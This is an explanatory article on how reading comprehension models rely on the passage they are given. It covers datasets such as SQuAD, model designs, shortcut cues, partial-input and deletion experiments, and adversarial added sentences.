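# How reading comprehension models rely on the passage they are given

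## What a reading comprehension model does with a question and a passage

A reading comprehension model is a program that is meant to answer a question using a text supplied with it. Since about 2015, these models have usually been neural networks, which learn the task from a large collection of worked examples. A chatbot does the same task when it answers from search results or an uploaded file.

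It is harder to establish whether a model's answer came from the passage than whether the answer is correct. A model can choose the right words because a sentence in the passage supports them. It can also choose them because that sentence repeats the words of the question, because the question begins with "when" and the passage contains only one date, or because the fact appeared in its training data. An ordinary test scores all these cases the same, so distinguishing them requires experiments that change the passage and record what happens to the answer.

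Each example is a triple of passage, question and answer. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) defines the task as estimating p(a | c, q), the probability of the answer a given the document c and the question q. Researchers also call the document the context or the passage.

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) includes an example from a standard dataset with a three-sentence passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla. In January 1880, two of Tesla's uncles found the money for him to leave Gospić and study in Prague. He arrived too late to enrol at Charles-Ferdinand University, and he lacked the required Greek and Czech. He attended lectures there anyway, without receiving grades. The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" and the answer is Prague. Only the sentence about the uncles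 supports that answer, which makes it the evidence sentence. It contains neither "city" nor "move", so a reader has to infer the move from Tesla leaving one place for another.

### Forms of the task

The first really large datasets used fill-in-the-blank (cloze) questions. Hermann and his co-authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, noticed that CNN and the Daily Mail summarize each online article in a few bullet points. They deleted one name from a bullet point and asked for it, which gave them about a million questions without anyone writing them. In one question, the blank replaces the name of the producer who will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, and the article gives the producer's name.

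Multiple-choice questions come with a list of possible answers. MCTest, a collection from 2013, has 660 stories with four questions each and four options per question. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) considered such hand-made collections too small for training modern models, and built a large one, *SQuAD*, that uses span selection instead. Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words in the passage, and the model has to identify where it starts and ends.

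In the least restricted form, free answers, the model generates its own words and need not copy from the passage. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) already listed free-form generation as one way to set up the task. The model is now usually a language model (a network trained to continue text) that receives one or more documents and a question in its prompt. This changes what an experimenter can infer from a correct answer, because a span model can answer "Prague" only if the passage contains the word, whereas a language model can produce it with no passage at all.

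### SQuAD and the questions without answers

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains 107,785 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote up to five questions per paragraph and highlighted the answers. They were told to use their own words, and the web page blocked copying and pasting, because a question that repeats its evidence sentence is too easy to match to that sentence. At least two other workers marked their own answers to each development and test question.

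Every question in this first version was supposed to have an answer in its paragraph. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) argues that this guarantee is a root cause of shallow success, because a model only needs to select the span that seems most related to the question, without checking that the text supports it. The paper's dataset, SQuAD 2.0, adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer. Crowdworkers wrote these questions to be relevant to the paragraph and made sure that it contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. One question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty. The paragraph mentions the treaty, which was about whale hunting, without naming it, but does name the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940.

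The strongest system they tried scored 85.8 on the old test and 66.3 on the new one (the scores are F1, explained below). People scored 89.5 on the new test, and a program that declined every question would have scored 48.9. For both people and machines, roughly half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions were exactly the plausible ones that the crowdworkers had in mind. Of 100 supposedly unanswerable questions that the authors checked by hand, 7 had an answer.

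The gap in scores had closed by 2020, when Sen and Saffari wrote in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* that models had overtaken the human baselines on both versions of SQuAD. High SQuAD scores have therefore been common for years, but they don't show how models achieve them.

### Exact match and F1

Rajpurkar and his co-authors score a span in two ways, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives one point if the prediction is identical to any reference answer and nothing otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It treats the prediction and the reference as unordered bags of words and combines precision, the share of predicted words that occur in the reference, with recall, the share of reference words that occur in the prediction.

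$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference answer is "Prague" and the model returns "city of Prague". Exact match is 0. One of the three predicted words is in the reference, so precision is 1/3. The prediction includes the reference's only word, so recall is 1. F1 is therefore (2/3) ÷ (4/3) = 0.5. If a question has several reference answers, the model gets its highest score against any of them, and the dataset score is the average over questions. On the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, the model scores 1 on both measures if it abstains and 0 otherwise.

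An F1 score of 0.5 can mean different things. "City of Prague" gets 0.5 against "Prague" because of the extra words, though it is correct. "June 1880" is wrong when the answer is "January 1880", but it also gets 0.5 because one of its two words matches. Free-form answers can score even lower when they are correct. "Tesla moved to Prague in January 1880" gets only 0.25 against "Prague". So when an edit to the passage lowers F1, it is worth reading the answers before concluding that the model failed to follow the passage.

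### How the question reaches the passage

All the designs below end by choosing among words, and all of them must relate the question to the passage at some point before that.

*Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) presents BiDAF, which is typical of the reading comprehension systems built before large pre-trained models. Its steps are easy to follow.

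1. Every word of the passage and of the question becomes a vector, a list of numbers. A recurrent network then passes over each text in both directions, so that the vector of a word also reflects its neighbours. Up to this point the two texts have not met.
2. The model compares every passage word with every question word and writes the results into a table, the similarity matrix. The entry for passage word *t* and question word *j* is a weighted sum of the numbers in the two vectors and in their elementwise product, with weights that the model learns in training.
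3. It reads this matrix in both directions. For each passage word, it turns the similarities into weights over the question words and takes the weighted average of their vectors, which tells the word what in the question concerns it. In the other direction, it takes each passage word's highest similarity to any question word, turns these maxima into weights over the passage, and averages the passage vectors accordingly.
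4. Another recurrent network goes over the passage words, whose vectors now carry information about the question.
5. The output layer gives every passage word a probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end. The model returns the span, with its start no later than its end, for which the product of the two is largest.

The softmax function turns scores into weights. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.

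Seo and colleagues also ablated BiDAF, testing versions with parts removed. The full model reached an F1 of 77.3 on SQuAD's development set. F1 fell to 73.7 without the attention from question to passage, and to 67.7 when the question was averaged into a single vector, the same for every passage word. Word-by-word matching with the question evidently helps a lot, but 67.7 is still a high score for a model given only an average of the question. Half of the 50 errors they sorted by hand were boundary errors, like "1 to 7" for "articles 1 to 7".

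BERT has no separate matching stage. It is a transformer, a network whose layers repeatedly update each word's vector with a weighted mix of the others, a process called self-attention. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained it to guess hidden words in books and Wikipedia. For reading comprehension, they joined the question and passage into one sequence, with a separator between them. Every word can attend to every other word in every layer, so passage words take in the question from the start.

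On top sits a span head, which is remarkably small. It consists of one start vector *s* and one end vector, and these are the only new parameters that the task requires. If *T<sub>i</sub>* is the final vector of word *i*, the probability that the answer starts there is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{s \cdot T_j}}$$

and the end works the same way. The score of a span is the sum of its start score and its end score. For SQuAD 2.0, Devlin and colleagues let an unanswerable question have its "answer" at a special token that opens the sequence. The model gives a real span only if the best one beats this no-answer score by a margin, which they chose on the development data to maximise F1. How readily such a model abstains is thus partly a setting that its developers choose.

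A decoder language model, the design behind current chatbots, receives instructions, documents and question as one prompt and then produces the answer word by word. Each word's probability depends on the whole prompt and on the answer so far. Unlike BERT, the model lets each position draw only on earlier text. If the documents come before the question, the network computes the vectors of the passage words without access to the question, and the positions of the question and the answer later attend back to the passage. If the question comes first, the vectors of the passage words can incorporate it, but they still cannot draw on any text that follows the passage. An earlier recurrent network by Hermann and colleagues also took document and question as one long sequence, in either order.

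Devlin and colleagues measured how much the restriction lowers the accuracy of a span model by training two versions of BERT, one with attention in both directions and one with attention only leftwards. F1 on SQuAD was 87.9 with both directions and 77.8 with one, and adding a bidirectional recurrent layer on top of the one-directional version raised it to 84.9. The drop makes sense for a span head, which has to score "Gospić" without any influence from the later words "for Prague". It should not be assumed to hold for a language model that writes its answer after the whole prompt, and the networks compared had only about 110 million parameters.

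A decoder outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary, with no span head or list of allowed positions. Both the passage and what the model learned in training affect these probabilities. Researchers have since looked inside such networks for attention heads (the small units that carry out attention) that draw more on one source than the other.

### Sentences competing for weight

Softmax makes the weights on a passage add up to 1, so a higher weight on one part means less weight for the rest. This matters for nearly every experiment with edited passages. *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016) uses softmax in its simplest form. Its reader scores each passage word against the question, applies softmax to the scores, and answers from the weighted average of the word vectors.

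This hypothetical example scores whole sentences of the Tesla passage instead of words, to keep the arithmetic short. The model gives the sentence about the uncles a score of 2, the one about the lectures 1, and the one about the late arrival 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the evidence sentence, the one about the uncles, gets most of the weight.

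Now someone adds a fourth sentence, "A friend of Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880." It has no bearing on where Tesla went, but it shares more words with the question than the evidence sentence does, including "city" and a form of "move", and the model scores it 2.5. The total rises to 23.29, and the new sentence takes a weight of 0.52. The evidence sentence has the same wording and the same score of 2, but its weight falls by more than half, to 0.32, because the new sentence scored higher.

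Deleting the evidence from the original passage raises the weights of the two remaining sentences to 0.73 and 0.27, although their scores are still 1 and 0. The lecture sentence now has more weight than the evidence had, although it contains nothing about a move. A model that has to answer from these weights and cannot decline will base its answer on the remaining sentences.

These scores are invented to illustrate competition for weight. Real models score words, often through many layers, and an added sentence can also change the vectors of the sentences around it.

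### Cues that can stand in for the evidence

A cue is any feature of the input that a model uses to choose an answer, whether or not that feature supports the answer. Using a cue can be reasonable. For example, sentences that answer a question often share words with it. It becomes a problem when the cue favors an answer that the passage doesn't support.

The most obvious cue available to a model is word overlap between the question and the passage. Sen and Saffari trained a BERT model on each of five datasets and tested every model on every test set. The more words an answerable question shared with its passage, the more of the five models got it right. For unanswerable questions, higher overlap went with fewer correct refusals. This second result is stronger evidence that models rely on overlap, because the passage contains no answer that the shared words could help locate. Still, it is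 a correlation, and unanswerable questions worded like their passages may be harder for other reasons.

The type of answer a question needs narrows the candidates further. "When" calls for a date and "who" for a person. In BiDAF this association is visible before the model combines the passage with the question. The vector for "when" in the question lies close to those of years in the passage, and the vector for "where" lies close to those of places. To test how well answer type alone would work, Sen and Saffari wrote a rule that returns the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when" and so on. It scored an F1 of 30.0 on SQuAD 2.0, where their BERT model scored 75.6. The 30.0 should be read with caution because about half of those test questions have no answer. A program that always abstained would get about 50, and the rule may owe some of its score to cases where it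 found nothing to return. On the Tesla passage, a rule that took the first town would give Gospić.

A model can use an entity's position and frequency in the passage without reading the question. Hermann and colleagues report that the most frequently mentioned entity in a CNN article is the right answer 30.5 percent of the time. A random guess would be right about 4 percent of the time, because an article contains about 26 entities on average. Chen and colleagues built a simple classifier for the same data with eight kinds of feature and removed them one at a time. Accuracy on the development set was 67.1 percent with all eight. It fell to 60.5 percent without exact matches between the words around the blank and those around the candidate answer, to 63.7 percent without the candidate's frequency, and to 65.9 percent without the position where it first appears in the article.

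On SQuAD 2.0, the order of sentences seems to matter less. When Sen and Saffari shuffled the sentences of each passage, F1 fell from 75.6 to 70.5. Shuffling also separates pronouns from the names they refer to, so not all of that loss is due to position.

The question alone can cue a model to answer from parametric memory, the facts stored in its weights during training. Hermann and colleagues saw an early form of this problem in Daily Mail headlines. Given a headline about what fish oils might help to fight, with the blank in "prostate ___", a model that had learned word sequences from the newspaper would fill in "cancer" whatever the article contained. They replaced every name and entity with an arbitrary marker and reshuffled the markers each time an example came up, so that nothing learned about a name could help. In a similar dataset that kept the real names, Kaushik and Lipton suspected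 that models had memorised attributes of particular people.

SQuAD also keeps the names in its passages. Those passages come from Wikipedia, as does much of BERT's pretraining text. This overlap does not show that BERT answers SQuAD questions from memory, and a span head can only select words from the passage anyway. A language model that generates its answer is not limited to those words. If it answers "Prague", the word may come from the sentence about the uncles or from a biography of Tesla in its training data, and we cannot tell which from the answer alone.

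### Edits and the responses they call for

In the Tesla passage, nearly every cue points to the same sentence. It contains the support, comes first, and includes both the name and the year from the question. As long as the passage stays the same, a model that relies on the sentence's position or on the matching name or year looks like a model that relies on the support. Context reliance is therefore defined as how much a model's answer changes when the passage is changed and the question stays fixed. Researchers measure this with perturbations, which are controlled edits to the input.

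A change in the answer is not good or bad in itself. It depends on what the edit did to the meaning.

| What the edit does | Example in the Tesla passage | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Preserves the meaning | "leave Gospić for Prague" becomes "go from Gospić to Prague" | Keep the answer: Prague |
| Changes the answer | "Prague" becomes "Vienna" | Change the answer: Vienna |
| Removes the evidence | The sentence about the uncles disappears | Abstain |

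A model can respond wrongly to an edit in two opposite ways. Oversensitivity is changing the answer when the relevant meaning has stayed the same, and overstability, which some papers call undersensitivity, is keeping the answer when the meaning has changed. Jia and Liang took the contrast from image recognition, where a classifier can change its label because of noise that no person would notice. They argued that a small edit to text usually does change its meaning, and that models typically fail by missing the change. Their example is a model that treats a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 as equivalent to one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881.

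When Jia and Liang appended misleading sentences to SQuAD passages, models often changed their answers. The underlying fault was overstability, although the changed answers look like oversensitivity. The models failed to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from an altered one that merely resembles it. Models can also be oversensitive. When Sen and Saffari added a filler word such as "really" or "actually" to each question, their SQuAD model's score dropped from 75.6 to 69.5.

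The Vienna row follows the task's convention that the passage overrides what the model remembers, though a person who knew Tesla's life might reasonably object. For a language model, the prompt has to establish this convention. A prompt that only supplies a document and asks a question leaves it unclear whether the user wants the answer in the document or the true one.

Removing evidence is the hardest of the three edits to interpret. Without the sentence about Tesla's uncles, the passage still mentions Charles-Ferdinand University and Tesla's lack of Czech. Someone who knows that the university was in Prague could infer the answer without recalling anything about Tesla. An experimenter therefore has to decide whether the remaining text still supports "Prague" before counting it as a failure to abstain. A model like BiDAF, which must always return a span, cannot abstain even when that is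 the correct response, so its answer after the deletion may reflect its output layer more than its use of the passage.

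## How much can be answered from part of the input

A high score on a reading test is weak evidence of reading if a program that barely reads can also pass. Researchers have checked for this with deliberately crude programs that match words and answer types, and with partial-input baselines, which are models trained and tested with the question or the passage withheld or scrambled.

### Matching words and answer types

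The eight-feature classifier that Chen and colleagues built for the CNN questions is one of the crude programs. It answered 67.9 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 66.8 percent for the best single neural network published before it. On the Daily Mail questions it scored 68.3 percent, just below the best earlier network's 69.0 percent. The neural network that Chen and colleagues presented in the same paper scored 72.7 percent on CNN.

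They then sorted 100 CNN questions by hand to see what the network did better. In 13 of them, the words around the blank appeared almost unchanged in the passage, and both programs got all 13 right. Another 41 reworded a single sentence of the passage, and the network got 39 of these right while the classifier got 32. Only 2 questions required combining several sentences, and 25 were so ambiguous, or contained such bad processing errors, that a person could hardly have answered them. On this sample the network was better mostly at recognizing paraphrases, and it had little opportunity in this dataset to do anything harder.

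Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, described a rule that would answer many span questions: pick a span of the type the question asks for that is close to words from the question. One of their examples asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage first mentions building activity in numerous palaces and churches, and a later sentence lists three buildings, including the church, with their dates. A careful reader would connect the two sentences, but the rule gives the right answer, 1688–1692, because those dates are next to the church's name.

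They turned the rule into a small model that adds a score for answer type to a score for how many question words occur within 5, 10 and 20 words of the span. It reached an F1 of 56.2 on SQuAD's development set and 36.6 on the test set of NewsQA, a collection of questions about CNN stories. Their stronger model, FastQA, reads the passage with a recurrent network and marks each passage word for how well it matches the question. Without these marks, the basic network had an F1 of 58.2 on SQuAD. Marking only whether each passage word appears in the question raised it to 71.8. The full FastQA model scored 77.1 on the SQuAD test set, compared with 77.3 for BiDAF, which compares every passage word with every question word.

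Weissenborn and colleagues concluded that FastQA, and probably its competitors too, mostly learn the rule of choosing an answer of the right type near the question's words. The rule covered 44 of the 50 correct answers they examined, but a model that understood every sentence would also give answers near the question's words. The mistakes are better evidence, and the rule accounted for 35 of the 55 they examined. One question asks which religion the Yuan discouraged in order to support Buddhism. FastQA answered "Tibetan", from a phrase about Tibetan Buddhism, although the same sentence goes on to mention the persecution of Taoism. A model could easily make that mistake if it looked for something religious next to the word "Buddhism", but probably not if it followed the sentence.

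### Withholding the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton ran partial-input baselines on five datasets. They made the passage-only versions by keeping each passage with its answer and assigning the questions at random. They made the question-only versions by replacing each passage with random words. For models that can only choose among words in the passage, they scattered the candidate answers among the random words.

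The experiments used existing architectures without changing them. QANet, then among the best systems on SQuAD, answered the span questions. The Gated Attention Reader, which goes over a passage several times and refines its word vectors each time, answered most of the fill-in-the-blank questions. A key-value memory network, which stores pieces of the passage and uses the question to look them up, answered the rest.

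In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book, and the question is the next sentence with one word missing and ten options to fill the gap. In Who-did-What, the question is the first sentence of a news article with a person's name removed, and the passage is another article about the same events.

| Dataset | Model | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
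|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN | Gated Attention Reader | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | Gated Attention Reader | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, names | Gated Attention Reader | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | Gated Attention Reader | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | Memory network | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
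| Children's Book Test, prepositions | Memory network | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |

All figures except SQuAD's are percentages of correct answers. On verbs and prepositions, the memory network did better without the story than with it. A model given the story could in principle learn to ignore it, so the lower full-input score is a weakness of this network. The 55.7 is more important because it means the rest of the sentence is enough to pick the right verb out of ten more than half the time.

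Always choosing the most frequent name on CNN gets 30.5 percent, which makes the passage-only score there less impressive. On bAbI, a set of 20 tasks with texts generated from templates, the passage-only models exceeded 50 percent on 14 tasks. On one of these, the model got 60 percent without the real question and 39 percent with it.

Kaushik and Lipton also gave a memory network only the last of the 20 story sentences, and concluded that this was enough for comparable accuracy. The network's score barely changed for names, from 22.6 to 22.8 percent, but fell for common nouns, from 31.6 to 24.8 percent. The Gated Attention Reader got 74.9 percent for names, so the memory network was already making poor use of the full 20 sentences.

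SQuAD appears to come out best, and Kaushik and Lipton called it unusually carefully designed. But its question-only score of 4.0 is hard to interpret. QANet had to pick a span from random words that replaced the passage, among which the experimenters had placed the answers to the relevant questions. It could fail because the question reveals little about the answer, or because it can't find where an answer starts and ends without a surrounding sentence, and the score doesn't separate these causes.

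A model that sees only the passage can't score high on SQuAD, because it has to give the same answer to every question about a paragraph. Each paragraph comes with up to five questions, and if all five have different answers, the model can get at most 20 percent of them exactly right. The passage-only QANet got 10.9 percent exactly right, which is not negligible by comparison.

### Retraining a model and deleting its input

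A partial-input baseline is a model trained on only part of the input, such as the question without the passage. Its score shows what share of the answers can be predicted from that part alone, but a model trained on the full input may reach those answers differently. A low score doesn't prove that the dataset requires the full input, since another architecture might find a cue that this one missed.

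To learn about a particular model, an experimenter has to leave the model unchanged and delete part of its input at test time. The edited text may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so a lower score can reflect the unfamiliar text as well as the missing information. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because it shows only that the model could answer without the deleted words. In the Tesla passage, for example, the name and the year both point to the evidence sentence, so a model that normally relies on the year can use the name when the year is deleted.

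Sen and Saffari tested this on normally trained BERT models by shortening the questions. (A related method, input reduction, keeps deleting question words as long as the answer stays the same.) On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, F1 fell from 73.5 with the full question to 61.4 with the first half and 50.3 with only the first word. The last score is high for a model that sees little more than "who" or "when", but the passages in their version averaged only 96 words and were paragraphs that people had marked as relevant, so the first word may leave few candidate answers. On SQuAD 2.0 the corresponding scores were 75.6, 36.4 and 22.8.

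In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues (2019) tested which reading skills the questions in ten datasets require. For each skill, they removed the information it depends on from the passages. If a model still answered a question correctly, they took that question not to require the skill. The model kept 89.2 percent of its original score on average when only the content words were left, and 78.5 percent when the words in each sentence were shuffled. They concluded that most of the questions the model already answered correctly do not necessarily require grammar or complex reasoning.

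Shuffling the words destroys more information than removing all but the content words. Reduced to content words, the Tesla sentence becomes something like "January 1880 two Tesla uncles found money leave Gospić study Prague", and most people could still answer from that. After shuffling, a reader can't tell whether Tesla left Gospić for Prague or Prague for Gospić. A model could still get "Prague" half the time by guessing between the two towns, so some of the 78.5 percent is probably luck. However, the model was trained on ordinary sentences, and retraining it on shuffled ones might well raise the score. That would mean that even more of the datasets' questions can be answered without word order than this experiment suggests.

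Deletion can also show how many sentences a question needs. *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (2018) found that a small set of sentences was enough to answer most questions in existing datasets. The paper introduced a selector that passes only such a set to the answering model. Across five datasets, accuracy was comparable to the best existing systems or better, training was up to 15 times faster, and the model was less affected by adversarial additions to the text.

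I wouldn't call this a shortcut. The sentence about Tesla's uncles really is all that the question about his move requires, and a model that ignores the rest of the passage is doing nothing wrong. The finding does mean that a high score on these datasets is poor evidence that a model can combine information from across a passage. (Deleting one sentence at a time can also give each sentence a score for its effect on an answer, which is a separate use of the method.)

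### Multiple-choice tests without the passage

The question-only test is fairer on multiple-choice questions than on SQuAD, because removing the passage leaves the answer options intact. In *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) trained two systems on RACE++, a collection of English exams for Chinese students. Both systems used ELECTRA, a pre-trained transformer, and scored each option separately, but only one was ever given the passages.

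On RACE++ itself, the system without passages answered 59.1 percent of questions correctly, compared with 86.8 percent for the system with passages and 25 percent for guessing. The system without passages also did better than chance on exams it had not been trained on. On DREAM, which asks about dialogues and has three options per question, it scored 46.1 percent, compared with 86.0 percent with the dialogue. On ReClor, a set of graduate-level logic questions, it scored 38.0 percent, compared with 48.8 percent with the passage.

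Raina and colleagues attribute these results to world knowledge. For example, one question asks about a charity, and anyone who knows what charities do would guess the answer, "sick children." But a system that trains on 100,000 exam questions without their passages may also learn how exam writers tend to phrase right and wrong options, and the score of 59.1 percent could reflect both. A set of debate speeches provided a check. The task is to decide whether a speech argues for or against a topic, and every topic has equally many speeches on each side, so neither world knowledge nor the phrasing of the options can help. The system without passages scored exactly 50 percent on this task.

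They also gave the normally trained system from 0 to 100 percent of each passage. Even at 0 percent it beat chance on the written texts and dialogues, though they expected the system trained without passages to mark the upper limit of what world knowledge can achieve. On the written texts, accuracy rose roughly linearly as the system received more of the passage, so the useful information seems to be spread throughout. On the speeches, however, the first fifth gave 64.5 percent accuracy, almost the same as the whole text at 65.0, while the last fifth gave 52.5. The system could read only 512 tokens (words or word pieces) and the speeches averaged about 1,000, so this "last fifth" usually came from near the middle of the speech.

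Multiple-choice questions can be written so that they are hard to answer from part of the input. For *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to write 4,340 new ones. The workers first had to pass a test of answering and writing questions, and the instructions gave questions answerable without the passage as an example of bad work. The researchers then removed the passage, the question or both from the input of a normally trained model, DeBERTa. Its accuracy dropped a lot in each case. Training it further on the reduced inputs did not improve accuracy significantly, so the questions and options contained no strong pattern for a model to learn.

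### Deleting one example from a language puzzle

Experimenters can run a question-only test on a prompted language model without retraining it, by leaving the passage out of the prompt. They can also instruct the model to abstain when the evidence is missing. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, review earlier tests of this kind. Some remove the whole context from a problem, and others offer multiple-choice questions with no correct option. Models often answered confidently anyway. However, removing the whole context cannot show which part of it an answer depended on.

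Majmudar and Filatova delete one piece of the input at a time. They use 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives some phrases in a language, on average 16, with their English translations, and asks the solver to translate new ones. The examples contain everything needed to do this, so solvers don't have to know the language. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient language of India and Sri Lanka, only one of the six examples contains the word *hoti* ("is"), which is needed for two of the eight questions.

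Their Question Damage Score counts the questions that lose a necessary word when one example disappears. Let *F<sub>ij</sub>* be 1 if example *j* contains word *i*, and 0 otherwise. Let *R<sub>r</sub>* be the set of words from the examples that also occur in question *r* or in its official answer. For a puzzle with *n* examples, the score of example *j* is

$$D_Q(j) = \left|\left\{\, r : \text{some } i \in R_r \text{ has } F_{ij} = 1 \text{ and } \sum_{l=1}^{n} F_{il} = 1 \,\right\}\right|$$

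The sum is the number of examples that contain word *i*. When it equals 1, deleting that one example leaves none that contain the word.

A shortened Pali puzzle has three examples and three questions. Questions A and B require translating *rājo nisīdati* and *rājo gāmassa devo hoti* into English, and question C requires translating "The meaning of the world is god" into Pali. The puzzle supplies the words for king, god and village separately.

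| Example | Needed word found only here | Questions affected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mahāmatto nisīdati*, "The minister sits down" | *nisīdati* | A | 1 |
| *samano tathāgato hoti*, "The philosopher is enlightened" | *hoti* | B and C | 2 |
| *upāsako pucchati*, "The disciple asks" | none | none | 0 |

Targeted deletion removes the highest-scoring example, here the one with *hoti*. For comparison, Majmudar and Filatova made a version of each puzzle with one example removed at random. They call a puzzle fragile if at least one of its examples scores above zero, and robust otherwise. They found 46 fragile puzzles and 7 robust ones.

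The score's main weakness is that it treats every distinct spelling as a separate word. In the full Pali puzzle, *samano* occurs only in the example with *hoti*. But another example has *samane*, "philosophers", and nouns like *mahāmatto* and *upāsako* show that a subject can end in *-o*. After the deletion, a solver could still work out *samano* from these, but could not work out *hoti* from the remaining examples. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that a solver may be able to infer a missing word form, and they claim only that a fragile puzzle is unsolvable by matching whole words. In an appendix, they go further and call the score a conservative lower bound, arguing that every part of a unique word must itself be unique. *Samano* is a counterexample because its stem also appears in *samane*, so some of the 46 may still be solvable. The score can also err in the other direction, because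 it ignores examples that are the only source of a rule about word order or agreement.

They gave the puzzles to three commercial language models in March 2026, with instructions to use only the information supplied and to write "N/A" if it was insufficient. The accuracies below are averages over the 53 puzzles and count abstentions as wrong. The last column shows how many puzzles a model abstained on after a deletion but not in the original version.

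| Model | Complete puzzle | Random deletion | Targeted deletion | New abstentions (random, targeted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.425 | 0.407 | 0.406 | 0, 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.313 | 0.241 | 0.293 | 10, 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.662 | 0, 2 |

Only Claude abstained at all often, and it did so about equally after random and targeted deletions. It had also abstained on 13 of the complete puzzles. Its abstentions therefore don't seem to depend on whether the deleted example mattered. The counts are by puzzle, so they can't show whether a model abstained on the questions that had lost their evidence.

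The drops in accuracy were small, and only Gemini's was statistically significant after targeted deletion. Small drops are not very surprising, because most questions in a damaged puzzle can still be answered. In the Pali puzzle, missing both *hoti* questions would lower the score by at most 0.25 if the other six answers stayed the same.

With all the examples removed, GPT-5.4 still scored 0.173, Claude 0.151 and Gemini 0.270. GPT-5.4 abstained on 10 of the 53 puzzles, Claude on 4 and Gemini on none. Majmudar and Filatova argue that only memorized knowledge can explain correct answers in this condition. The models could have memorized the puzzles, which are available online with their solutions, but they could also know the languages, which include Welsh, Swedish and Turkish. A model that has learned Welsh needs neither the examples nor the published answers. Here the model's knowledge replaces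 missing evidence, which is a simpler situation than when a passage contradicts what the model remembers.

To check the score, Majmudar and Filatova asked the same three models whether the original answers could still be derived after targeted deletion. Of the 46 fragile puzzles, Gemini judged 33 unsolvable, Claude judged 28 and GPT-5.4 judged 23. For 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini did at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original, and for 7 of these it did better. On the Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90. Majmudar and Filatova find the seven improvements especially hard to reconcile with reasoning from the examples. I think they are weaker evidence than that, because each model had one attempt at each version and Gemini also did worse on 14 puzzles it had judged still solvable, falling from 1.00 to 0.60 on one of them. With that much variation, I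 would expect some improvements.

Gemini scored 0.88 on the Pali puzzle both before and after the targeted deletion, which corresponds to seven of the eight questions. Two questions need *hoti*, so it must have answered at least one of them correctly after the word was removed from the examples. It could have done this without already knowing any Pali. The word *hoti* still appears in the question that asks for an English translation, where a solver could guess "is" from the surrounding words for king, village and god. All the questions were in the same prompt, so a model could then copy *hoti* into its Pali translation. The Question Damage Score misses this possibility because it counts a word as lost once no example contains it. Gemini may also have known the word from its training, and the puzzle's overall score can't show which explanation is correct.

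## Adding a misleading sentence to the passage

Adding a misleading sentence keeps all the evidence in the passage and gives the model another option, whereas deleting text leaves it with fewer. The added option may match a cue better than the evidence does. Jia and Liang built the standard test of this kind on SQuAD in 2017.

### What makes an added sentence a fair test

Jia and Liang call any procedure that edits test examples an adversary. It takes a passage *p*, a question *q* and an answer *a*, in some cases also the model *f*, and returns a new example. Adversarial accuracy is the model's average score on the edited examples:

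$$\text{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v(A(p,q,a,f),\, f)$$

Here *D* is the test set, *A* is the adversary and *v* is the F1 score of the model's answer. Without *A*, the formula gives the ordinary test score.

The score is meaningful only if each edited example is valid and close to the original. An example is valid if a person would still judge the listed answer correct. Jia and Liang do not define closeness. If an edit is invalid, a low score may only show that the listed answer is no longer correct.

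Their adversaries add text to the end of the passage and leave the question and answer unchanged. The only requirement for validity is that the new text must not contradict the answer. They describe placing it at the end as somewhat arbitrary, though a sentence at the beginning would displace the topic sentence, and one in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. The placement mattered when they retrained a model.

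### Four ways to write the sentence

Their main adversary, AddSent, builds a sentence that resembles the question but is about something else.

1. It alters the question. It swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between words. It swaps names and numbers for the nearest word in GloVe, a collection of word vectors. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If no word changes, AddSent gives up and returns the original example.
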